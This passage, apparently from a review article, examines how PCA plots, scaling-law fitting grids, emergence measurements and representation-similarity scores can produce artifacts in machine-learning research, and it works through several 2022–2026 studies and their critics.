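The months form an ordered, evenly spaced list that closes on itself, so researchers who plot them have chosen inputs to which the ring calculation applies exactly. If they took only January to June from the ring example, no two items would be more than five steps apart, and the similarities would be the same as on a line. PCA would then draw an open arch instead of a circle, although each month's vector would be unchanged.

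The length of the list also sets the wavelengths. In the random-walk example with n items, component k has a wavelength of 2n/k items. The second component would therefore turn around at 1950 for the years 1900 to 1999, but at 1900 for the years 1800 to 1999. This turning point is an artifact of the query set, though a researcher could mistake it for evidence that the model represents the middle of the century in a special way. The order of the years would appear in the representations with either list.

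A turning point away from the middle is more interesting. A commenter on *the purposeful drunkard*, a forum post about PCA of random walks, warned against dismissing every such curve. The commenter wrote that when a process develops in stages, the second component tends to reach its extreme at the midpoint of the development, which can be far from the midpoint in time.

A circle of months can support claims of different strengths. The weakest is that the circle appears in a plot of these twelve items. To show that the calendar's order is in the data, researchers can analyze the full similarity table, without reducing it to two dimensions, and compare the result with those for shuffled month names. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, made this kind of check for weekdays by finding the shortest closed route through the seven average activations in the full space.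 The route always visited the days in calendar order, which is unlikely to be due to chance because seven points allow 360 different closed routes. To show that the model uses the circle to work out answers, researchers have to alter its activations and see whether the answers change in the way the circle implies.

### The month circle in the statistics of text

PCA cannot put twelve unrelated words in calendar order. If all the words were equally similar, every direction would have the same variance and no wave would stand out. Something must make January more similar to February than to July, and Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, trace it to how often words appear near each other in text. For words i and j they use the quantity

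Mᵢⱼ = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / ½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ)

where Pᵢⱼ is the probability of finding the two words close together and PᵢPⱼ is what it would be by chance. A pair that co-occurs twice as often as chance scores 1/1.5, or 0.67. In Wikipedia, M for two months depends mostly on the time between them, wherever in the year they fall. Karkada and colleagues call this translation symmetry.

Simple word-vector models learn the strongest eigenvectors of M, so training itself does something close to PCA. Karkada and colleagues proved that, under translation symmetry, items on a ring get paired sines and cosines, and items on a line get open waves whose frequencies are not whole numbers. The predicted curves match both word vectors trained on Wikipedia and activations from large language models, although the proofs cover only the word vectors. The theory also explains why simple probes can read dates and coordinates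 from activations, because a weighted sum of a few slow waves can approximate a straight line.

Karkada and colleagues tested whether the circle only reflects passages that list the months in order. From a table of M for 25,000 words, they deleted the 144 month-month entries out of 625 million and computed vectors of 1,000 dimensions from the rest. The months still formed a circle in the right order. (The plot leaves out May, which is also a common verb.) The deletion hardly disturbs the circle because many other words are seasonal. "Ski" occurs more with December than with August, and "beach" the other way round, so the months' positions can come from words like these. A handful of strongly seasonal words was enough to restore the circle, but the number words "one" to "seventeen" were not.

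In October 2026, Storan, Tolias and Miolane extended the theory to other kinds of symmetry in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*. They first repeated the month result on a smaller Wikipedia text, after separating the two senses of "may". The theoretical positions matched the real vectors with an average cosine of 0.96, where 1 is a perfect match, compared with 0.35 when they shuffled the month names. This comparison rules out a lucky fit to an arbitrary order, but it doesn't test the months against other smooth, ordered data. That test needs a null baseline that preserves smoothness.

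Storan and colleagues' analysis of Bach's chorales is better evidence that the data can supply an order. They computed vectors for the 24 major and minor chords from how often the chords occur near each other. In the strongest components, the chords form the circle of fifths, an arrangement music theorists have long used, in which neighboring chords are seven piano keys apart. The strongest wave completes five cycles when the chords are listed in piano-key order, unlike a phantom oscillation, but only one when they are listed by fifths. The rule that slow waves dominate phantom oscillations is therefore useful only when the researcher has fixed the order of the items independently.

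Storan and colleagues also reanalyzed a study in which language models seemed to place 188 stars and constellations on a sphere. In five of the seven models, the sphere was only the slowest in a series of wave patterns, like the circle in the ring example. A plot of just three components would not show the other patterns.

Storan and colleagues looked for the same structure in astronomy books, but their selection of books matters a good deal here. Out of 24 books, they kept the four in which co-occurrence was significantly correlated with real positions in the sky. At their threshold of 0.05, about one book would pass by chance. The vectors from the four books matched the sky with an average cosine of 0.55, compared with 0.22 for shuffled positions. This is a fair demonstration that some texts contain the pattern, but a general Wikipedia text 130 times as long showed no sign of it. The researchers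 acknowledge that they chose months, chords and stars because the statistics of these words have the required symmetry, and that many families of words will not have it.

### A helix from nuclear physics

Kitouni and colleagues faced the phantom problem in 2024, when they trained small networks to predict properties of atomic nuclei, such as the energy that holds them together. The networks received the numbers of protons and neutrons as arbitrary symbols. After training, the first three components of the vectors for these numbers formed a helix in numerical order.

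They gave two reasons for thinking that the components were meaningful. The first was that the networks retained most of their accuracy with all but the first few components set to zero. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the first few components of PCA always keep as much of the variance as possible, so the networks could stay accurate even if the waves had no significance of their own.

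The second reason is that the plots also separated even numbers from odd ones. This is more convincing because smoothness cannot produce a pattern that alternates from each number to the next, and because the standard energy formula in nuclear physics has a matching term, which depends on whether protons and neutrons can form pairs.

Kitouni and colleagues also altered the helix to see how the network's predictions changed. Stretching it shifted the predicted energies by a constant amount, and widening it sharpened the downward curves in them. So the network's output depends on these directions. However, the team had fitted the helix to the part of the plot that looked most like one, so it is unclear how well it describes the other numbers.

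### Interventions on months and weekdays

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that when Meta's Llama-3.1-8B answers a question such as "What month is six months after August?", it treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and then converts 14 to February. A circle of months would also suit such questions, but the model doesn't answer by starting at August and moving halfway round.

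Feucht and colleagues showed this by copying part of the model's activations from one prompt into another. When they copied the part that encodes the sum from "6+8=" into an unrelated month question, the model answered "February" about as reliably as it normally answers month questions. In the other direction, copying from the August question into an addition problem made the model answer 14, or sometimes 114. Counting both kinds of answer, this worked more than 60 percent of the time across all the month questions. Sums of 3 and 15 also produced different numbers, although both correspond to March, and a position on a twelve-month circle could not have preserved that difference.

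The circle does exist in this model, at the month's name in the prompt. But the model combines the two numbers at layer 18, at the end of the prompt, and a circle for the answer becomes reliably detectable at that position only at layers 22 to 25. The model encodes the sum in waves with periods such as 2, 5 and 10, which suit decimal numbers. Feucht and colleagues trained probes for these waves on ordinary addition, then used the probes to change the model's answers about months, weekdays and hours. This required amplifying the waves tenfold, so they are probably not the whole mechanism.

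Gupta and colleagues asked whether the stretches between the days on the same model's weekday circle mean anything. A curve-fitting procedure fills the gaps between the seven points, so the circle is always partly the researcher's work. Earlier studies had suggested that positions between the days do have meaning. Joshua Engels and colleagues, for example, found that phrases for early times of day pushed a weekday's activations toward the previous day and phrases for late times pushed them toward the next, as if the circle represented time continuously.

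Gupta and colleagues reproduced these shifts with 22 clock times. The largest was only 6.3 degrees, while neighboring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases such as "very rainy" caused shifts of similar size. When they moved the activations halfway to the next day in prompts like "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", the predicted time changed by less than 0.02 hours. Moving them the same distance in a direction off the circle, derived from early and late times, changed it by one to two hours, so the model does represent the time of day, but not on the circle.

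Uncertainty between two days does not fill the gaps on the circle either. As prompts went from "always on Monday" toward an even split with another day, the activations moved toward the center of the circle but stayed in line with one of the two days. In nearly 33,000 excerpts from web pages, the activations for each day were widely scattered, mostly because the preceding text shifted all seven days together. After Gupta and colleagues subtracted this common shift, seven separate clusters remained.

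Wurgaft and colleagues moved activations along the weekday circle and found that the model's answers changed smoothly from one day to the next. They did this close to the output, where a change in activations translates almost directly into a change in the probabilities of the answers. When Gupta and colleagues did the same at layer 2, the answers changed in steps, with little change near each day and rapid change in between. The steps arise partly because the model has seven separate words for the days, but a weaker version of the effect remained when Gupta and colleagues excluded those words from the measurement. Weekdays are also an unusually favorable case for finding separate states, and Gupta and colleagues have not yet run the same tests on a concept that varies continuously, such as color.

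## Scaling laws fitted to a grid of model sizes

A company can usually afford to train a large language model only once, so it has to decide beforehand how big the model should be and how much text to train it on. Researchers base this decision on scaling laws, which are formulas they fit to many small training runs and then extrapolate. Here each query is a whole training run, and the model sizes researchers try form the grid. The most widely used fitting method gives answers that depend on the grid's width and position.

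### The Chinchilla formula

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. They recorded each model's loss, which is lower the better the model predicts the next token, and described it with the formula

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and tokens. The exponents α and β describe how quickly the loss falls as N and D grow, and A and B set the size of the terms containing N and D, respectively.

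A training run takes about C = 6ND arithmetic operations, so on a fixed budget a bigger model must be trained on less text. The best size for the budget lies between a model that is too small and one that is trained on too little text. Under the formula, this size grows in proportion to C^a, where a = β/(α + β), and the best number of tokens grows in proportion to C^b, where b = α/(α + β).

An influential 2020 study by Jared Kaplan and colleagues recommended making the model 5.5 times bigger for every tenfold increase in compute, but using only 1.8 times more text. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that model size and text should each grow about 3.2 times. To test this, they trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It clearly outperformed Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters trained on 300 billion tokens with the same compute. Hoffmann and colleagues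 attributed their disagreement with Kaplan partly to a training setting and partly to the choice of model sizes, since many of Kaplan's models had fewer than 100 million parameters and the trend curves slightly.

The team estimated the exponents in three ways. The one that others have copied most is known as Approach 2:

1. Choose several compute budgets and train models of different sizes on each. Hoffmann and colleagues used nine budgets, from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²¹ operations.
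2. For each budget, plot the loss against the logarithm of N, fit a parabola, and take its minimum as the best size.
3. Plot the logarithms of these best sizes against the logarithms of the budgets and fit a straight line. Its slope is a, and extending it gives the best size for a larger budget.

Repeating the last step with tokens instead of parameters gives b. The results were a = 0.49 and b = 0.51.

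### Why the parabola misses the minimum

Czech, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2*, tested the method on noise-free losses computed from the formula itself, so they knew the right answer. They used five budgets with 15 models each and centered every grid exactly on the true optimum. When α and β were equal, Approach 2 recovered the right answer almost perfectly. With the published Chinchilla exponents, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, the fitted line had the right slope but the wrong intercept.

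A short calculation shows why. Let x be the natural logarithm of N/N\*, where N\* is the true best size for a budget. Near N\*, a small change in size neither raises nor lowers the loss, which is only possible if αA/N\*^α = βB/D\*^β. Along a fixed budget, the formula therefore becomes

L = E + k(βe^(−αx) + αe^(βx))

where k depends on the budget but not on x. If α = β, the curve is symmetric around x = 0, and a parabola fitted to a centered grid has its minimum in the right place. If α is larger, the loss climbs more steeply toward small models than toward large ones. With the Chinchilla exponents, it rises 12 percent more at one sixteenth of the best size than at sixteen times the best size. A parabola can't be steeper on one side, so the best-fitting one has its minimum on the shallower side, where the model is too large and the token count too small.

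Changing E raises or lowers the curve and changing k stretches it vertically, but neither moves the fitted minimum sideways. The shift depends only on α, β, the width of the grid and the number of points. Three points, at 1/16, 1 and 16 times the best size, would give a token count 7.5 percent too low. With the 15 points that Czech and colleagues used over the same range, the error is 5.1 percent.

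A narrower grid helps more, because any smooth curve looks like a parabola close to its minimum. For the Chinchilla exponents, Czech and colleagues report an error of 0.3 percent in the line's intercept when the grid runs from half to twice the optimum, and 4.1 percent when it runs from one sixteenth to sixteen times the optimum. The intercept is a logarithm, so the 4.1 percent error corresponds to a 5.1 percent error in tokens.

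Since the shift is the same at every budget, it changes every estimate by the same factor. On logarithmic axes, this moves the whole line up or down but leaves the slope correct. More runs of the same kind would not reveal the problem, and the points would still lie on a line.

### Grids that are off center

In a real study, researchers don't know the optimum in advance, so they have to center each grid on a guess. Czech and colleagues simulated a wrong guess by centering the grids at three times the best token count. This shifted the fitted minimum toward the grid's center even when α and β were equal, by 4.0 percent for the narrowest grid. The loss curve has a sharper bend away from its minimum than at it, so a parabola fitted mostly to one side puts the minimum too close to the grid's center.

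An error of this kind also leaves the slope unchanged if it is the same at every budget, but it changes the slope if the guesses get worse as budgets grow. In another simulation, the grid was centered correctly at 10¹⁷ operations and drifted to three times the best token count at 10²¹. With equal exponents and the narrowest grid, the estimate was right at the lowest budget and 4.0 percent too high at the highest. This made the line through the estimates too steep, and the error from a wrong slope keeps growing as the line is extrapolated further. At 10²⁴ operations, the prediction was 6.1 percent too high.

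The table gives the percentage errors in the predicted token count at 10²⁴ operations. The figures come from Open Athena's *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2*, an earlier web version of the study. The last three columns are for a surface on which α is three times β.

| Grid, relative to its center | Chinchilla, centered | Chinchilla, constant offset | Chinchilla, drift | α = 3β, centered | α = 3β, constant offset | α = 3β, drift |
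|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 to 2 times | −0.3 | +7.1 | +11.6 | −1.7 | +19.2 | +34.6 |
| 1/4 to 4 times | −1.3 | +5.7 | +9.8 | −6.5 | +14.4 | +30.0 |
| 1/8 to 8 times | −2.9 | +3.4 | +6.9 | −13.9 | +7.0 | +23.0 |
| 1/16 to 16 times | −5.1 | +0.2 | +3.1 | −23.1 | −2.4 | +14.0 |

Narrow grids do best when centered and worst when off-center, so no single width is safe. The +0.2 is nearly perfect only because two errors of opposite sign happen to cancel.

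The published Chinchilla exponents are themselves doubtful, so the direction of these errors should not be used to correct the real Chinchilla results. DeepMind never released the raw losses, and according to *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026), later analyses use 245 points that other researchers transcribed from the published figures. Epoch AI's *Chinchilla Scaling* refit the data and found that the exponents from the original direct fit were inconsistent with the proportions DeepMind had chosen for Chinchilla. Czech and colleagues fitted 217 of the Chinchilla runs and got α = 0.35 and β = 0.46. With β larger than α, a centered grid would give too many tokens instead of too few.

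### The Llama 3 data

Czech and colleagues also looked at plots from real studies by DeepMind, Meta and DeepSeek. In all three, some grids had more points on one side of the minimum than the other, and the imbalance varied between budgets. They quantified the consequences for Llama 3, using losses from real training runs that they read off a plot in Meta's report.

Their Approach 2 fit gave b = 0.537, the same as Meta's. They extended the line to 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, the budget of the largest Llama 3 model, and compared it with a direct fit of the whole formula to the same runs. Approach 2 predicted an optimum with about 60 percent more tokens than the direct fit did. Because the loss changes little near the optimum, an error of this size wastes a much smaller percentage of the compute. Czech and colleagues estimate that a model built to the Approach 2 prediction would waste 6.5 percent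 of the compute budget, meaning that a better-proportioned model could reach the same loss with that much less. At their assumed prices, the wasted compute is worth $1.4 million, with a 90 percent interval from $412,000 to $2.9 million.

The 60 percent estimate is the difference between two extrapolations from measured losses. Czech and colleagues did not train full-size models in both proportions to compare them. When they simulated a Llama 3 experiment with a narrow, drifting grid, the waste was only 0.2 percent because the fitted exponents are almost equal. If Meta's real grid caused the 60 percent figure, its faults must be less regular than a steady drift.

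Filtering the data suggests that the choice of model sizes caused at least part of the estimated waste. The researchers removed points that lay much farther from the minimum than the grid reached on the other side, then dropped budgets whose losses showed no clear valley. For Llama 3, this brought Approach 2 into agreement with the direct fit and eliminated nearly all of the estimated waste. On the Chinchilla data, the same filters only reduced the estimated waste at Chinchilla's own scale from 37.9 percent to 12.5 percent. Both results use the direct fit as the standard, so they measure how closely the two methods agree, and both methods could still be wrong.

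### Fitting the whole formula

Hoffmann and colleagues had already tried a direct fit, Approach 3, which needs no parabola but has to find five numbers at once. Many researchers consider it unstable. Czech and colleagues propose a simpler version. For any fixed α and β, the formula is a weighted sum of 1, N^(−α) and D^(−β), so ordinary least squares finds the best weights E, A and B exactly. They therefore only have to search over α and β, which they do by trying a 32 by 32 grid of candidate pairs and refining the best one.

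Open Athena compared the methods on 9,216 noisy simulated experiments with very unequal exponents and a drifting grid. The worst error in the exponent a was 716 percent for Approach 2, 44 percent for the original form of Approach 3 and 34 percent for the new method. The last two were typically about equally accurate. This result is more favorable to Approach 3 than the web version, which described it as fragile even on noise-free data. Approach 2 did worse even with equal exponents and centered grids, which suit it. Its estimates were unbiased there, but their variance was about eight times higher.

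All these simulations assume the formula is true. If real losses depart from it, a direct fit will also depend on which model sizes the researchers trained. The original study gives some sign of such a departure. Hoffmann and colleagues found that their fitted formula matched the low-budget runs less well than the high-budget ones.

### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

Loss usually falls smoothly as models grow, but scores on particular tasks sometimes jump. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that extrapolating from the smaller models would not have predicted it. This matters for safety because a dangerous ability might appear without warning.

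*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that many of the jumps came from how researchers measured performance. If an answer counts as correct only when all five of its tokens are right, a model that gets each token right independently with probability p answers correctly with probability p⁵. Across four models with p = 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, per-token accuracy rises in equal steps, but the scores are 0.2, 3, 17 and 59 percent.

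A small test makes this worse. With 100 questions, the weakest of these models has a 78 percent chance of getting none right and so seeming to lack an ability it has to a slight degree. A coarse grid of sizes also hides the stages in between. At the time, Schaeffer and colleagues could query only four sizes of OpenAI's GPT-3, with 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. The largest was 26 times the size of the next largest, with no model available between them.

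Schaeffer and colleagues tested the explanation on multiplication and addition problems. When they scored GPT-3's answers by counting wrong tokens, the same answers showed gradual improvement instead of jumps. When they kept the all-or-nothing score but generated more test questions, even the smallest model did better than chance. They also reviewed claimed cases in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, and found that more than 92 percent involved one of two all-or-nothing scores. This doesn't mean that 92 percent of the claims are false. They rescored only some of the cases, and they said explicitly that language models might still have real emergent abilities.

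### One training run per size

Studies of emergence usually train a single model at each size, using one random seed to set its starting weights and the order of its training data. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) show in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* that the choice of seed can determine whether performance jumps at all as model size increases. They trained small networks to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers, using 200 seeds for each network size. At many sizes, the results fell into two clusters, with some runs succeeding and others failing badly.

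As the networks grew, the share of successful runs mostly rose gradually, while the most common result jumped from failure to success. In a similar counting task with the same training data and settings, one seed gave a sharp jump across sizes and another gave an almost straight line.

Chance alone can easily produce a convincing threshold. Suppose 30, 50, 70 and 90 percent of runs succeed at four successive sizes. A researcher who trains one model per size will see a single clean jump from failure to success 54 percent of the time. The jump comes at the second size in 22 percent of all such studies, the third in another 22 percent and the fourth in 9 percent.

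Averaging over seeds only partly solves the problem. In the counting task, the successful runs kept improving as the networks became wider, but average accuracy fell and then rose because the proportion of runs that succeeded changed.

The two clusters remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced all-or-nothing accuracy on the addition task with a continuous measure, the highest loss on any token in the answer. This counts against the view that better scoring makes every jump disappear. The same was true for the Qwen2.5 model with 500 million parameters on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. To imitate separate training runs with less compute, the researchers reset the model's final layers 80 times and trained each resulting copy further on a mixture of news and exam questions. When exam questions made up 10 percent of the mixture, some copies never learned to answer in the required format and scored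 near zero, while others scored at least 25 percent, the level of guessing. All copies of a model three times larger learned the format. This is good evidence of a jump in following the format, but only weak evidence about knowledge, since many of the successful copies scored barely above chance.

### Which jumps survive

The jumps in GPT-3's arithmetic scores disappear with a finer score and a larger test. Jumps still appear within individual training runs, where a model either acquires a skill or doesn't. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, observed such jumps in Pythia, a family of small language models with saved copies from throughout training. They used five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds each. On a task that required repeating an earlier sequence, some of the smaller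 models never succeeded, while all ten models at each of the two largest sizes did. Models of the same size succeeded at different points in training depending on the seed, but larger models succeeded earlier on average.

Each of the main tests used a single prompt, a very small query set, though Baherwani and colleagues report that the findings also held with several prompts. Their stronger evidence comes from copying the model's attention patterns, which determine which earlier tokens it draws on at each point, from a copy saved just after the jump into one saved just before it. This recovered most of the missing performance. The scoring rule cannot explain that recovery, because something in the model had changed between the two copies.

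A precise threshold in model size is much harder to defend, because it may change with the random seed. Zhao and colleagues did find some real minimum sizes. On the addition task, successful runs appeared abruptly at three layers, and on the counting task, no single-layer network succeeded on the longer sequences, however wide it was. But these minimums were well below the sizes at which most runs succeeded, so a study with one run per size would probably have placed them too high.

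## Do image and text models converge on one representation?

Language models learn from text and image models from pictures, but in 2024 four researchers at MIT argued that the two kinds of model represent things more and more alike as they improve. Their main evidence is how often the models agree on which of 1,024 captioned pictures are most alike. This agreement falls sharply when there are many more pictures to choose from.

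### The hypothesis and its evidence

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that neural networks with different training data and goals are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's comparison of human perceptions to shadows on the wall of a cave. In the hypothesis, pictures and sentences are shadows of the same events, so a model that learns enough from either should recover the structure of those events.

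Huh and colleagues gave a mathematical argument for an idealized world in which every event produces exactly one image and one caption, and neither loses any information. Certain training methods produce vectors whose similarity for two observations a and b approaches, up to a constant,

log [ P(a, b) / (P(a)P(b)) ]

where P(a, b) is the probability that the two observations occur close together in time and P(a)P(b) is what it would be by chance. Because each image has exactly one caption, two images occur together exactly as often as their captions do. The image model and the text model therefore end up with the same table of similarities.

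To test the idea on real models, Huh and colleagues took 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia. They ran the images through vision models, such as Meta's DINOv2, and the captions through language models from the BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA families. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more it agreed with the vision models. The highest agreement score was only 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the researchers left open whether this is strong agreement obscured by noise or weak agreement with major differences still to explain.

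### Counting shared neighbors

The vectors of two models can have different lengths, and their individual numbers have no common meaning, so researchers compare how each model relates the items to one another. For every item i, they list the k items whose images are closest to it in the vision model, and the k items whose captions are closest to it in the language model. The mutual nearest-neighbor score is the average fraction of the two lists that overlaps:

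score = average over i of (number of items on both lists) / k

Huh and colleagues used k = 10. A small example could use five items and k = 2, with each model placing the items along a single line.

| Item | Position, image model | Position, language model | Two nearest, image model | Two nearest, language model | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beagle | 0 | 0 | cat, poodle | poodle, cat | 2 |
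| Poodle | 3 | 1 | cat, beagle | beagle, cat | 2 |
| Cat | 1 | 4 | beagle, poodle | poodle, beagle | 2 |
| Bus | 10 | 11 | car, poodle | car, cat | 1 |
| Car | 12 | 10 | bus, poodle | bus, cat | 1 |

The models share 8 of 10 neighbors, for a score of 0.8. Random lists would score 0.5, because each contains two of the four other items. In general, chance overlap is k/(n − 1), or about k/n for a large set. For 10 neighbors among 1,024 items, it is 0.0098. A score of 0.16 is about 16 times the chance level, but the two lists still share fewer than two of their ten items on average.

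With k = 1, the score in the example falls to 0.4. The image model puts the beagle closest to the cat, the language model puts it closest to the poodle, and they also disagree about the other two animals. These differences don't affect the score for k = 2 because the example has only three animals, so each one's two nearest neighbors are the other two in both models.

### Adding more pictures

Something similar can happen with 1,024 pictures spread thinly across an encyclopedia's subjects. Suppose twelve of them show churches. Two models that distinguish churches from everything else will each fill a church's list with ten of the other eleven, so the two lists must share at least nine items. The models will therefore score at least 0.9 on the churches, even if they rank the similarities among them completely differently.

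In April 2026, researchers critical of the hypothesis tested whether the agreement held in a larger set. With k fixed, the score between a vision model and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008 as the pool of possible neighbors grew from 1,024 pairs to 15 million. Chance overlap also fell, to less than one in a million, so 0.008 is still thousands of times higher than chance. But the researchers found that most of the remaining matches were near-duplicates their filter had missed, such as the same picture shifted by a few pixels.

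To test whether the decline occurs only because a more crowded set makes the test harder for any two models, the critics compared pairs of language models and pairs of vision models on the same growing sets. Their scores stayed between 0.35 and 0.62. With k = 1, these scores fell by at most half as the set grew to a million image-caption pairs, while the scores between vision and language models fell by a factor of fifty. The decline persisted when the critics reselected the best-matching layers at each size. It also persisted when they replaced the Wikipedia captions with detailed descriptions of about 500 words, although these raised the scores. Smaller experiments with video and sound gave the same pattern.

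The score stayed stable as the set grew when the critics kept k, the number of nearest neighbors compared, at 1 percent of the items. At 1,024 items this is the original setting of 10 neighbors, but at 15 million it is 150,000. Two models can agree fairly well about which 150,000 pictures are closest to a picture of a beagle even if they have little in common beyond grouping dogs together.

A new sample of 1,024 pairs from Wikipedia would probably not have revealed the problem, since it would be just as sparse. The score depends partly on the number of possible neighbors, which determines how close a "nearest neighbor" has to be. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) makes the related point that activations depend on the input data as well as the model, so the models alone are unlikely to explain how similar their representations are.

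### Stronger language models and richer captions

The hypothesis predicts that agreement will grow as models improve, so the trend matters more than any single score. The trend is clear with 1,024 pairs, but with a million pairs and 10 neighbors, the differences between language models shrink and the trend disappears. It returns when the number of neighbors is 1 percent of the set. Better language models seem to agree more with vision models about broad groupings, but not about which individual items are closest.

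The critics also tested 55 language models, many newer than those in the 2024 study, on the original 1,024 pairs. They extended the original trend lines to the newer models and measured the fit with R². For four tests of reasoning and knowledge, R² was between −1.75 and −0.58, meaning the trend lines fit worse than simply guessing the newer models' average. For two measures closer to ordinary text prediction, R² was 0.30 and 0.49, so the trend partly continued.

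Whether the trend has stopped therefore depends on how researchers measure a language model's strength. The critics give more weight to the reasoning tests because recent models score close to the maximum on some of the older tests. They got the same result after excluding models with extra training in following instructions or reasoning. However, they compared the language models only with versions of DINOv2, so they did not test what happens when language and image models improve together.

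Pairing each image with a single caption also favors agreement, because in reality many captions can fit the same picture and vice versa. The critics used two other datasets, one with 12 generated images for each text prompt and one with 11 generated captions for each image. As they added images, a picture's nearest neighbor was often another picture for the same prompt, while the prompt's nearest neighbor belonged to a different picture. The score fell even when they counted any picture for the right prompt as a match.

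This fall is weak evidence that the models disagree, because the ordinary score does not distinguish disagreement from a difference in how many items each side has. When the critics defined the neighborhood by a fixed distance instead of a fixed number of items, the score remained stable.

Huh and colleagues had acknowledged that their mathematical argument strictly requires one-to-one pairs. They gave "I believe in the freedom of speech" as an example of a sentence that an image could hardly convey. They also found that agreement increased with longer captions, as they expected if short captions leave out information in the image. The critics confirmed that agreement increased, but in their experiments it leveled off at 100 to 250 words, still well below the agreement between two models of the same kind.

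### Why larger networks look more alike

Two months before the density experiments, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, identified a different problem with similarity scores, which can rise with network size even if the networks have nothing in common.

The effect is strong in centered kernel alignment (CKA), a popular measure that compares two models' full tables of similarities. If K and L are the tables after subtracting the average vectors, the linear version is

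CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² · Σ Lᵢⱼ²)

where the sums cover all pairs of items, including each item with itself. Suppose both models produce pure noise, with d independent random numbers for each of n items. Each item is still very similar to itself in both tables, so the tables match along the diagonal. The diagonal adds about nd² to every sum. The other entries add about n²d to each sum of squares, but in the sum of products they cancel out on average. CKA is therefore about

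nd² / (nd² + n²d) = d / (d + n)

For 1,024 items, this gives 0.2 for vectors of 256 numbers, 0.5 for 1,024 and 0.8 for 4,096. The effect is smaller for real activations because they vary mostly along a limited number of directions, but wider networks still get higher scores. Chance overlap in the nearest-neighbor score is k/(n − 1), which does not depend on the vector length d.

Searching for the best-matching layers inflates both kinds of score. Nobody knows in advance which layer of a vision model should match which layer of a language model, so Huh and colleagues compared all pairs of layers and reported the highest score. Two networks with 10 layers each have 100 pairs, and two with 32 layers each have about 1,000. If the scores were independent random numbers with a normal distribution, the highest would typically be 2.5 standard deviations above the average for 100 pairs and 3.2 for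 1,000. Neighboring layers resemble each other, so the real difference is smaller. But more capable models tend to be both wider and deeper, so the effects of width and depth can both look like growing agreement.

### A zero point from shuffled captions

Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects with a permutation test. They shuffled the captions among the images, using the same shuffle for every layer, then repeated the whole search and recorded the highest score. From 200 such shuffles, in their standard procedure, they took a threshold τ that only about 5 percent of the shuffled scores exceed, and converted the real score s into

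calibrated score = (s − τ) / (1 − τ)

with any negative result set to zero. For example, a pair of narrow networks might have a raw score of 0.36 and a threshold of 0.20, and a pair of wide networks a raw score of 0.60 and a threshold of 0.50. Both calibrated scores are 0.20, so the apparent advantage of the wide networks disappears.

The team applied this calibration to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using the same 1,024 images and captions. Linear CKA's correlation with the language models' capability ranking fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after calibration. The correlation for Procrustes distance, another measure that uses the full geometry, fell from 0.89 to 0.39. The correlation for the nearest-neighbor score stayed near 0.85.

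These results damage the original study less than they may appear to. Huh and colleagues had tried CKA at the outset and found only a very weak trend. They chose the nearest-neighbor score partly because they doubted that the exact similarity between unrelated things, such as an orange and Bill Gates, mattered. The calibration therefore preserves the trend their argument relied on, and what it mostly removes is a trend they did not use. Choosing a measure after seeing the results has its own risks, though. Huh and colleagues also averaged the language models' activations over all tokens of a caption, after finding no strong agreement using only the last token.

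The shuffling also can't detect the problem with sparse data, because it destroys agreement about both broad categories and fine details. A calibrated score above zero shows that the images and captions are related, but not how detailed the relationship is.

### How much of the hypothesis remains

Gröger and colleagues concluded that models converge on which items are near each other, but not on the overall geometry. They call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, after Plato's student, and write that it "refines rather than refutes" the Platonic hypothesis. They reason that two models with the same geometry must also have the same neighborhoods, but the reverse need not hold. Evidence for shared neighborhoods is therefore compatible with the Platonic hypothesis but supports only a weaker claim.

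The critics object to calling this agreement local. The ten nearest items out of 1,024 are about the closest 1 percent, and models can agree on them simply by recognizing the same categories. The density experiments support this objection, because agreement on the few nearest items almost vanished once closer items were available.

Another of the critics' experiments suggests that the models share some finer structure. They took photographs from ImageNet, a large collection sorted into classes, and had an AI model write long captions for them. They then ranked the distances between all pairs of items in each image model and each text model, and correlated the rankings across the two kinds of model. The agreement was 51 to 58 percent as strong as the agreement between two vision models. Within individual classes, it was 77 to 85 percent as strong. If the models shared only broad categories,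 the percentage should have been lower within classes.

On the same photographs, the critics reduced each model's activations to their first few principal components. The correlation between image and text models was 0.75 with three components and 0.55 with all of them. The additional components were not just noise, since pairs of vision models still agreed with them included, as did pairs of language models. The critics concluded that models of the same kind represent fine details consistently, but that image and text models arrange those details differently.

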